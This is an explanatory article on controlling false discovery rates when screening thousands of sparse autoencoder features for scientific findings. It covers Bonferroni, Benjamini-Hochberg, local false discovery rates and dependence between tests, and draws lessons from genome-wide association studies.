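# False discovery rates when screening thousands of model features for scientific insight

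## What a feature dictionary is and how it is screened

Feature screening is a way to look for new scientific knowledge inside a trained neural network. Researchers break the network's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, and test each one for a link to something of interest, such as a disease, the function of a protein or the mood of a text. The usual tool for extracting features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry is one feature. With so many features, some will appear linked to the outcome by chance, and the screen alone does not show which ones. A widely used measure of these errors is the false discovery rate, the average share of chance links among all the features a screen keeps.

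### Why look inside a model

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the idea as "microscope AI". People train a model to predict some body of data, work out what it learned, and then use that knowledge themselves. The paper cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared pictures of a network's insides to the view through a telescope, which is remarkable more for what people learn about the stars than for what they learn about the telescope.

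*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the scientific case for this by arguing that ordinary statistical methods rely on human assumptions, typically look for linear relationships and cannot handle huge data sets of mixed kinds. Neural networks can handle such data, but nobody can directly read the patterns they learn.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* gives an idea of what success might look like. It examines Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Nine SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier work had tied Alzheimer's to chemical marks on the DNA, not to fragment length. Goodfire then built a simple classifier from 11 length measurements, chosen from 2,478 candidates using a cohort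 of 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from another cohort. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78 (guessing gives 0.5). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so the classifier could be excellent or barely useful. Fragment length might also reflect how the laboratories collected the samples, as Goodfire acknowledges. The company calls the approach "hypothesis triage", which seems accurate.

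### From activity to features

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations. The small protein model ESM-2-8M, for example, produces 320 numbers for every amino acid in a protein. It would be convenient if each number, or neuron, stood for one thing, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the leading explanation, superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it stores them as overlapping directions. Reading out one feature then also picks up some interference from the others, which stays tolerable as long as only a few are present at once. (Neurons can look muddled without any overlap, too, when the feature directions simply do not line up with the neurons.)

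An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a value for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

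$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activations and so pushes most features to exactly zero on any given input. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of that feature's direction. Otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Other designs keep only the $k$ largest activations, or penalise the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

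The SAE learns its dictionary from the model's activity alone, and outcomes such as disease labels or protein annotations are used only at the screening stage. This loss also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary entry matches a concept. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore call the entries "latents", to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the model supposedly uses. Most other authors call the entries "features" without marking the difference.

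Dictionaries range in size from thousands of features to tens of millions. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, expanded the 320 neurons of each ESM-2 layer into 10,240 features. For Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 4,608 features in each of 18 layers. The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 language models have from about 16,000 to a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. In the Claude dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word),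 and 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Such "dead" features cannot produce a finding, true or false, so only the live features count in a screen.

### A screen from start to finish

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran a screen on two butterfly species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*. Local subspecies of the two imitate each other's wing patterns and can look almost identical, but biologists know a few small marks that separate them. The researchers wanted to see whether the screen would find those marks using only the subspecies labels.

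DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, divided each photograph into 256 patches and produced an activation vector for each patch. An SAE with 16,384 features, trained on about 24,800 *Heliconius* images, turned each vector into feature activations. Comparing subspecies requires one value per feature per photograph, so the study used the largest of the 256. This is sensible for small wing marks, because an average would hide a mark that covers only two patches, but a different way of combining the values could produce a different ranking.

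Next came the comparison with the outcome, here the subspecies. Take every possible pair of photographs with one from each side, and count the pairs in which the first has the higher value. This count is the Mann-Whitney $U$ statistic. Divided by the number of pairs, $n_1 n_2$, it is the same quantity as the AUROC above, and the researchers rescaled it into a score they call selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

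A feature that is higher in one subspecies in 95% of pairs scores 0.9. One that cannot tell the two apart scores about 0.

They then ranked the features by selectivity and gave the top five for each of three pairs of subspecies to a co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wings. The specialist was asked what each feature responded to and whether it was a known diagnostic trait. For every pair, three to five of the features were known diagnostic traits, including the highest-ranked one (the fringe of the hindwing, for instance). For one of these features, the *melpomene* photograph with the strongest response was a mislabelled *erato*.

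This screen had no cut-off for what counts as a finding. It ranked the features, and a specialist looked at the top of the list. That worked because field guides already described the traits. The specialist would have had less evidence for judging an unknown trait. Beattie and colleagues state that they validated an instrument and discovered nothing new about butterflies.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, list the usual ways of scoring language-model features as correlations, differences between class averages and separate statistical tests for each feature. Proteins already have many annotations, so Simon and Zou compared features with those instead of with an outcome. They took 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from the curated database Swiss-Prot and scored how well each feature's active positions coincided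 with each concept. For each of the about 4.4 million feature-concept pairs, they tried five activation thresholds and kept the best.

A language model can name features in place of a specialist. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and asked it to describe the feature. They then had it predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, using the description and Swiss-Prot's notes on those proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features, so descriptions like these are often the only ones available. The unlabelled features could reveal new biology, but there is no reference for checking their descriptions.

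### What chance alone produces

To judge how surprising a high score is, we compare it with the scores we would expect under the null hypothesis. For a butterfly feature, the null hypothesis is that its activation is unrelated to subspecies. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. One way to estimate it is to shuffle the subspecies labels at random a thousand times and recompute the score after each shuffle. If 30 of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is about 0.03. People very often misread this as the probability that the feature is a fluke.

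A significance threshold is the p-value below which the researcher declares a finding, by convention often 0.05. A false positive is a feature that passes the threshold although its null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, and it grows with effect size and the amount of data.

Now take a dictionary of 16,384 features and an outcome that has nothing to do with any of them. When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each feature has a 5% chance of landing below 0.05. The expected number of features that pass is

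$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

All 819 are false positives. If the features were independent of one another, the count would nearly always fall between about 760 and 880. Real features overlap in what they respond to, so false positives tend to come in groups and the count can vary much more, but the average stays at 819. Looking only at the top of the list helps less than one might hope, because the smallest of 16,384 p-values from pure noise averages about 0.00006, which would look very convincing to anyone who did not know how many features were tested.

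*Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* calculates that just ten independent tests at the 0.05 level carry a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, raises the same problem in interpretability research. A search of 32,000 features for links to sentiment may well turn up hundreds, and most of them may be false if the search doesn't correct for the number of tests.

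Even when some features do track the outcome, most of the screen's findings can be false. Suppose that 100 of the 16,384 features track it and that the test has 80% power. The screen then flags about 80 of those features and 814 of the others, so roughly nine in ten of its findings are false.

The obvious way to reduce false positives is to use a stricter threshold. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,285 features from models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests against 141 later diagnoses, a total of 604,185 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about 30,000 of these would pass by chance. *Glyph* instead divided 0.05 by the number of tests, which gave a threshold of about 0.00000008, and 4,463 associations still passed. Such a strict threshold reduces statistical power, so the screen will rarely detect effects that are real but modest.

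The other remedy is held-out data, which is data kept out of every step that chose or named a feature. A feature ranks at the top partly on merit and partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to new data. A second test at 0.05 on fresh data would pass only about 41 of the 819 false positives above. Simon and Zou chose their features on 25,000 proteins and scored them again on another 25,000. Holland and colleagues tested their 4,463 associations in patients who had played no part in the search. Of these associations, 69% held up in a group of 3,667 patients from the same site and 74% in a group of 17,224 from another. One would expect the higher rate at the original site, and the researchers attribute the reversal to the sizes of the groups. If they are right, some of the associations that failed in the smaller group were real, but the test lacked the power to detect them.

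### Leads and claims

People use a screen either to get a list of leads to check or to establish a claim, such as that a certain pattern on a CT scan precedes liver cancer. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* describes a common view of this trade-off, in which the priority is to miss few real effects in exploratory research and to keep false positives low in confirmatory research. The two uses therefore need different error rates. A biologist with five butterfly features to examine can tolerate two that lead nowhere, but a doctor who is told that a scan pattern predicts cancer needs that particular claim to be true.

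## The error rates and how they are calculated

Statisticians use several error rates, which differ in what they count. Suppose a screen tests $m$ features, and the null hypothesis is true for $m_0$ of them. The screen selects $R$ features, of which $V$ are false discoveries. The researcher knows $m$ and $R$ but can't tell $m_0$ or $V$ from the screen.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that $V$ is at least 1. It suits decisions that a single error would spoil. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) gives the example of picking one new treatment from several that beat the standard one. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano) proposed the k-FWER, the probability that $V$ is at least $k$, for researchers who can tolerate a few errors. Neither rate accounts for the number of features selected, so five errors among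 ten selected features count the same as five among a thousand.

The false discovery proportion (FDP) takes length into account, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over repetitions of the screen:

$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = E(\text{FDP})$$

The maximum is in the denominator so that the FDP is zero when the screen selects nothing. Benjamini and Hochberg saw screening as one use of the FDR. A company that tests many chemicals for a possible drug wants as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. Someone who screens a feature dictionary faces much the same tradeoff.

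The FDR never exceeds the FWER, because the FDP is at most 1 and is 0 when there are no false discoveries. So any method that keeps the FWER below 10% also keeps the FDR below 10%.

### Two rules, worked on ten p-values

The Bonferroni rule selects every feature with a p-value at or below $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $m$ is the number of tests. Each feature with a true null hypothesis has a chance of at most $\alpha/m$ of passing. If there are $m_0$ such features, the chance that any of them passes is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m$, which is no more than $\alpha$. This holds however the tests depend on one another. A similar argument bounds the k-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries. At a cutoff $t$ the expected number of false discoveries is at most $mt$, so the k-FWER is at most $mt/k$, and a cutoff of $k\alpha/m$ keeps it at or below $\alpha$.

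The Benjamini-Hochberg rule controls the FDR instead. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place $i$ with its own cutoff, $i\alpha/m$. It then finds the last place at which the p-value is at or below its cutoff, and selects every feature up to and including that place. For ten p-values and a level of 0.10 this gives:

| Place | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | q-value |
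|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.900 |

Bonferroni keeps two features and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. The fourth p-value misses its cutoff (0.041 against 0.04), but Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps that feature because the fifth p-value meets its cutoff, and the procedure also keeps every feature with a smaller p-value.

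At a cutoff $t$, the expected number of false discoveries is at most $mt$, so if $r$ features pass, a cautious estimate of the false share is $mt/r$. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their rule picks the longest list for which this estimate is at most $\alpha$. Stopping at the fourth feature gives $10 \times 0.041 / 4 = 0.1025$, which is slightly too high. Including the fifth gives $10 \times 0.048 / 5 = 0.096$, which is within the limit. The fourth feature therefore passes along with the fifth, because the estimate applies to the list as a whole.

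The last column gives each feature's q-value, the lowest FDR level at which the rule would still select it. This is the smallest value of $mp/i$ among that feature and all the features below it in the table. *The Positive False Discovery Rate* (Storey, 2003) introduced the term for a slightly different error rate, described below, but researchers now commonly use it for these adjusted p-values too. Storey's methods also estimate $m_0/m$ from the data, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg in effect assumes that it is 1. Estimating it increases power when many effects are real, but would make little difference in a dictionary where 99% of the features are unrelated to the outcome.

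Benjamini-Hochberg can detect many more real effects than Bonferroni. In one of the 1995 simulations, with 32 independent tests of real effects of varying strength, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and Benjamini-Hochberg 65%. Neuvial and Roquain (2012) point out in *On False Discovery Rate Thresholding for Classification under Sparsity* that the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff always lies between the Bonferroni cutoff and no correction. When there are few real effects, it is close to the Bonferroni cutoff, so the advantage shrinks.

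### What an FDR of 10% leaves open

An FDR guarantee of 10% applies over the long run and not to any given data set, so Storey warns against reading it as "at most a tenth of this list is false". No rule that ever selects anything could guarantee an FDP of at most 10% in every data set, because if none of the features is related to the outcome, every selection has an FDP of 1.

Suppose a team uses independent tests to screen 50 outcomes, all unrelated to the model's features. With Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10, about 45 of the screens select nothing and have an FDP of zero. The other five or so each produce a list of features, all of them false discoveries. The FDP averages 10% across the 50 screens, as the rule guarantees, but it is 100% in the lists, which are the only results the team will look at.

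Storey's alternative, the positive false discovery rate, averages the FDP only over screens that select something. It equals 1 in this example. If half of all screens select something, an FDR of 10% corresponds to a positive false discovery rate of 20%. Storey cites a published genetics study that confused the two rates. However, no rule can keep the positive false discovery rate below a chosen level in every situation, so researchers can only estimate it.

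Easy discoveries can also hide a high error rate among the surprising ones. If a list of 100 features for some disease contains 90 that respond to things every doctor knows about and 10 that are surprising, it can have an FDP of exactly 10% with all 10 surprising features false. If the researchers then write a paper about the surprising features, the 10% figure is useless to their readers. Feature dictionaries seem prone to this problem because they often contain several entries for nearly the same thing, and each copy of an obvious feature lengthens the list and loosens the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for the other features.

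A stronger guarantee is possible, such as keeping the FDP below 10% in at least 95% of screens. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) shows that this kind of guarantee is closely tied to the k-FWER. A list of 50 features has an FDP above 10% exactly when it contains six or more false discoveries, so bounding the FDP means limiting the number of false discoveries, with a limit that grows with the list.

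Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applied the k-FWER to a real SAE dictionary. The data came from an experiment on political opinion in which 1,033 people read one of two versions of a tweet and then explained in their own words why its writer had joined a campaign. Carlson ran the answers through Google's Gemma 2 2B model and tested whether each of 12,005 live features was active equally often in the two groups. Carlson found two features with the FWER held at 5%, and 11 with the probability of five or more false discoveries held at 5% instead. One of the 11 was for mentions of a prestigious author or institution. Four of the 11, more than a third of the list, could be false without breaking that guarantee. The method used the bootstrap (repeated random reweighting of the data) to account for dependence between features. Its theory covers only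 small values of $k$, so it can't yet bound the FDP of a long list.

### The expected false share of a list

An error rate describes what a rule guarantees. Before running a screen it is also useful to know how many false features to expect, and three numbers are enough for that. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of features with a real effect, $\pi_0 = 1 - \pi_1$ the share without one, and $t$ the cutoff. On average, $m\pi_0 t$ features without an effect pass, along with $m\pi_1 \times \text{power}$ features that have one. Dividing the false ones by the total gives

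$$\text{expected false share} = \frac{\pi_0\, t}{\pi_0\, t + \pi_1 \times \text{power}}$$

The number of features cancels out of this ratio, so a dictionary of a million features is no worse than one of 16,000 at the same cutoff, provided that the same share of its features is real. That condition may be hard to meet. If the larger dictionary has the same hundred relevant features and many more irrelevant ones, $\pi_1$ falls and the false share rises. Storey proves that the ratio is exactly the positive false discovery rate at a fixed cutoff if the tests are independent and real effects are scattered at random among them.

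The table below applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 100 of 16,384 features track the outcome, and extends the example to stricter cutoffs. The calculation assumes that the test score is normally distributed and that all 100 real effects are equally strong.

| Cutoff | Power | Real features selected | False features selected | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 80 | 814 | 91% |
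| 0.01 | 0.59 | 59 | 163 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.31 | 31 | 16 | 34% |
| 0.0001 | 0.14 | 14 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 0.0000061 (Bonferroni at 0.10) | 0.04 | 4 | 0.1 | 2% |

Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10 would typically set a p-value cutoff near 0.00009. It would find about 13 of the 100 real features, along with one or two false ones. Bonferroni would find about four real features. Both methods are valid, and the better choice depends on how much effort it takes to follow up a false lead.

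More data lets the screen find more real features without adding false ones, which changing the cutoff cannot do. Doubling the number of inputs raises power at a cutoff of 0.0001 from 14% to 53%. The screen then selects 53 real features and the same 1.6 false ones, so the false share drops to 3%.

Low power also makes lists hard to reproduce, even when most of their members are real. At 14% power, a real feature from the first list has only a 14% chance of appearing on a second list from fresh data. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. About 7% of the genes, or 422, appeared to differ between the groups, but only 51 stood out clearly enough to report. Efron expected a repeat of the study to produce another list of about 50 genes that overlapped little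 with the first, though most of the genes on both lists might be real.

### The error rate of a single feature

None of the rates so far applies to a particular feature. The local false discovery rate does. It is the probability that a feature's null hypothesis is true, given that feature's own score. Let $z$ be the score on a scale where features without an effect follow a standard normal distribution, and write $f_0(z)$ for that distribution's density and $f(z)$ for the density of all the scores together. Then

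$$\text{local false discovery rate}(z) = \frac{\pi_0\, f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

This rate comes from a model in which every case is either null or real. In the prostate study, 17 genes had scores between 3.1 and 3.3. If every gene were null, we would expect 2.68 scores in that range. So about 2.68 of the 17 genes, or 16%, are probably null, but we can't tell which ones from the scores. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few genes. Efron got 24% by fitting a smooth curve to all the scores.

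The FDR of a list is the average of the local rates of its members. The average includes the strongest features, which are nearly all real, so a feature at the cutoff is more likely to be false than the average suggests. In the table above, the list at a cutoff of 0.0001 is 11% false on average, but a feature right at the cutoff has a 23% chance of being false. Efron also found local rates about twice the FDR near the extremes of the prostate data. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10 selected 60 genes from that data, and nine of them had local rates above 20%.

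The distinction between the FDR and the local rate matters for an example in the 1995 paper, a trial of two heart attack treatments. Of 15 comparisons, the one for deaths had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. At a level of 0.05, this result is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg but not under Bonferroni, and Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the trial supports the statement about deaths. But this was the weakest of the four findings the rule selected, and the FDR guarantee applies to the four as a group. The local rate would be more relevant for a reader who cares only about deaths, though 15 p-values are far too few to estimate it.

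Efron suggests reporting cases with a local rate of at most 20%, though he admits that this threshold is subjective. The rate can also be adjusted for prior knowledge. Suppose a gene has a local rate of 40% in a study where 90% of genes are null. If earlier research had already given that gene a 50% chance of being real, its rate falls to about 7%. The same adjustment would apply to a model feature that biologists had reason to suspect before the screen. A plausible description that a language model writes after the screen doesn't justify the adjustment, because it isn't prior evidence.

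### When the tests depend on one another

Every score in a feature screen is computed from the same inputs and labels, so the scores can be dependent. If the diseased patients happen to be older than the others, for example, the scores of all features that respond to signs of age will shift together. Bonferroni remains valid under any such dependence, but Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid only under some types.

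When the tests are independent and the p-values continuous, the rule's FDR is exactly $\alpha m_0/m$, so it never exceeds $\alpha$. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the guarantee to a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score for one null feature must never make high scores for other features less likely. Normally distributed scores meet this condition if the tests are one-sided (they look for effects in only one direction) and no null feature is negatively correlated with any other feature.

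Feature dictionaries probably do not meet the condition of independence or positive dependence. Two features that rarely fire together, such as one for French text and one for German, can easily have negatively correlated scores. Another reason for doubt is that screens tend to use two-sided tests, since nobody knows in advance whether a feature will be more or less active in sick people. Carlson expects the dependence between SAE features to be complicated enough to rule out any method that assumes independence or positive dependence.

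Benjamini and Yekutieli left the question of two-sided tests open. For about twenty years most statisticians believed that Benjamini-Hochberg would control the FDR for normal scores with any correlations, and simulations supported this belief. Dobriban (2026) disproved it in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are null and one hidden factor influences all the scores. For some values of that factor, real effects lengthen the list of discoveries and loosen the cutoff while the null scores also become more extreme. At a level of 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104.

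An overshoot of 4% is nothing to worry about, but larger ones are possible. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs examples in which the FDR at a level of 0.10 reaches about 0.121 for two-sided tests and 0.152 for one-sided tests. The ratio of the FDR to the chosen level can grow without limit as the level gets smaller. These examples are artificial, and ordinary correlations seem to inflate the FDR less. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) simulated six kinds of dependence and found the rule robust and often stricter than necessary, although the published comparison involved only 40 tests. On this evidence, a feature screen run at a level of 0.10 probably has an FDR close to 0.10, but there is no proof that it does.

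Researchers who want a proof can use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It runs the same rule with $\alpha$ divided by

$$H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

and it is valid under any dependence whatsoever. The cost is considerable. For ten tests $H_m$ is 2.93, so a level of 0.10 becomes 0.034, and only the first of the ten p-values in the table survives. Bonferroni kept two of them, also without assuming anything about dependence, and with a stronger guarantee.

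For 16,384 features, $H_m$ is about 10.3, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff is looser than Bonferroni's only from the eleventh-smallest p-value onward. The correction therefore helps only when the list of findings is long. In the *Glyph* screen of medical scans and records, 4,463 of 604,185 associations passed Bonferroni at 0.05, and a Benjamini-Yekutieli cutoff at the same level would have been at least 320 times looser. The looser cutoff is better only if the aim is a list of leads, since it gives up Bonferroni's protection against even one error.

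Dependence affects the FDP of a single screen more than it affects the average FDP. Dependence is weak when most pairs of tests are nearly uncorrelated. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that, in large screens, the FDP under weak dependence behaves much as it does under independence, and that the dependence mainly changes how much the FDP varies. When one factor affects every feature, the FDP can vary greatly from one screen to the next.

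Suppose, for example, that a screen always selects 30 real features and also tests 16,284 null features, whose scores are normally distributed. A shared factor gives every pair of null features a correlation of 0.1. A one-sided test at a cutoff of 0.001 produces 16 false discoveries on average, the same as without the correlation. If the null features were independent, the number of false discoveries would usually lie between 9 and 25, and the FDP between 23% and 45%. With the shared factor, the expected number is below one when the factor is two standard deviations low, which gives an FDP of about 2%. It is 78 when the factor is two standard deviations high, which gives an FDP of about 72%. Roughly one screen in forty would have an FDP at least that high.

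Benjamini-Hochberg can make such a swing worse. The rule treats a burst of small p-values from null features the same as a burst from real effects, so it loosens the cutoff when it should tighten it. A researcher can roughly gauge this risk by shuffling the outcome labels many times and counting how many features pass a fixed cutoff each time. Shuffling breaks the features' link with the outcome but keeps the correlations between features. If most shuffles yield two or three features and a few yield eighty, the average is a poor guide to any one list from that dictionary.

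## What genome-wide association studies teach, and where the comparison fails

Geneticists have screened large numbers of correlated variables since the mid-2000s, and they adopted their present methods after an earlier approach failed badly. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers look for differences in people's DNA, called variants, that are associated with a disease. Most variants are changes to a single letter of the DNA. Researchers measure hundreds of thousands of them in each person and test each one separately by comparing how common it is in people with and without the disease. A feature screen has the same form, with features in place of variants.

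### Candidate genes

Before such scans became affordable, researchers chose a gene that seemed relevant and tested one or two variants in it. For depression, they most often chose the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. A very large number of studies followed from the idea that one version of this gene makes people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes, with little agreement between research groups. Pooled results were available for 26 of these genes, and seven had a significant link to depression.

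In 2019, researchers published a much larger test of the 18 genes most studied for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and a preregistered plan. They tested 16 well-known variants for links to up to eight measures of depression. One variant had a very small effect on current symptoms, which was significant at a threshold corrected only for the 16 variants. No variant had a significant interaction with trauma or poverty. One gene, *DRD2*, was linked to depression in one data set but not in the other, and the 18 genes as a group were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. With samples this large, the researchers would almost certainly have detected effects as large as those in the earlier papers, so most of the earlier findings were probably false.

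The earlier samples were far too small. In a survey of studies that combined a gene with an environmental stress, the median sample was 345 people. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting even the strongest single variant from a later GWAS. By the formula in the previous section, if one in a hundred of the tested genes matters and the test has 10% power, 98% of the results with p < 0.05 are false. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) cites flexible analysis as another cause, since researchers could choose among several outcomes. Journals probably made this worse by favoring significant results. In the survey of gene-environment studies, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones.

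Someone who picks a few features with suggestive descriptions and tests each at p < 0.05 is repeating the candidate-gene approach. Serotonin genes were a reasonable guess for depression, backed by decades of pharmacology, yet studies of them still produced mostly false positives. A feature that a language model has labelled "inflammation" probably deserves less trust than those genes did.

### Where the threshold comes from

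A GWAS usually requires a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which is the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 divided by one million tests. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, and testing two variants that always occur together amounts to testing one. Geneticists therefore use an effective number of tests, estimated here at one million, which is the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false positive as a scan of the whole genome.

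Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace the genome-wide significance threshold to an early guess of 100,000 genes, with five variants per gene and two versions of each variant. The gene count was much too high, but better methods happened to give a similar threshold. A project that mapped human variation found about 150 effective tests per 500,000 letters of DNA. The genome has about three billion letters, which gives 900,000 tests and a threshold of 5.5 in 100 million.

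Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the significance threshold by simulating studies in which every finding was false. They took the genotypes of 2,989 British people who had served as a comparison group in disease research, labeled a random half of them "cases", and tested 359,491 variants for differences between the halves. They recorded the smallest p-value and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The smallest p-value was below about 2.2 in 10 million in 5% of the repetitions, so using that value as the threshold keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Dividing 0.05 by this threshold gives about 228,000 effective tests, well below the number of variants tested. They then extrapolated to a scan of every variant in the genome and got about 693,000 effective tests, for a threshold of 7.2 in 100 million.

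The same method works for features. An analyst shuffles the outcome labels, runs the screen, records the smallest p-value, and repeats this a few thousand times. If 5% of these minima fall below 0.00001, a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 5,000 effective tests, and its threshold is about three times looser than plain Bonferroni. Formulas that estimate the effective number directly from the correlations are faster but can be badly wrong. Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried one and got 33,279 tests instead of 228,000, which would have made the threshold about seven times too loose.

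They also argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, even when a laboratory has measured only part of it. Suppose someone tests one randomly chosen variant and gets a p-value just under 0.05. The result is almost certainly a fluke, because very few variants affect any given disease, yet by the usual rules a single test needs no correction.

By the earlier formula for the expected false share, a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by the power divided by the threshold. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the multiplier is 16, which is strong support for a hypothesis that started at even odds. But if only ten variants in a million matter, the odds rise from 1 in 100,000 to just 16 in 100,000. At the genome-wide threshold and 50% power, the multiplier is ten million and the odds become about 100 to 1. The same reasoning applies to someone who tests a single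 feature from a dictionary of a million because it looked interesting.

### Replication

After the scan, geneticists use a second group of people to retest the variants that passed. With far fewer variants to test, they can use a much looser threshold. For 44 variants, it is 0.05/44, or about 0.001. Each effect must also go in the same direction as before, although it will usually look smaller, because variants are more likely to pass the scan when their effects are overestimated.

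*How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study* (Pearson and Manolio, 2008) reports that within about two years this routine had produced nearly 100 robustly replicated regions of the genome associated with as many as 40 common diseases. Two decades of candidate-gene research on depression had produced almost nothing comparable. The strict threshold, replication in a second group, and much larger samples all contributed to this difference.

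In a genome-wide association study, replication in a second group of people is most informative if researchers recruited them and processed their samples differently from the first group. Many feature screens instead set aside a random part of one data set for replication. This guards against selecting features by luck, but any quirk of the data set will be in both parts.

### Counting families of features

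If a variant affects a disease, the variants that usually accompany it will also be associated with the disease, and dozens may pass the threshold together. Geneticists count them as one finding. They take the variant with the smallest p-value, group it with all nearby variants that correlate strongly with it, and repeat this with the variants that remain. They also retest the other variants in the region while controlling for the one with the smallest p-value. A variant that passed only because it accompanies that one will no longer be associated with the disease, and a variant that still is counts as a separate finding.

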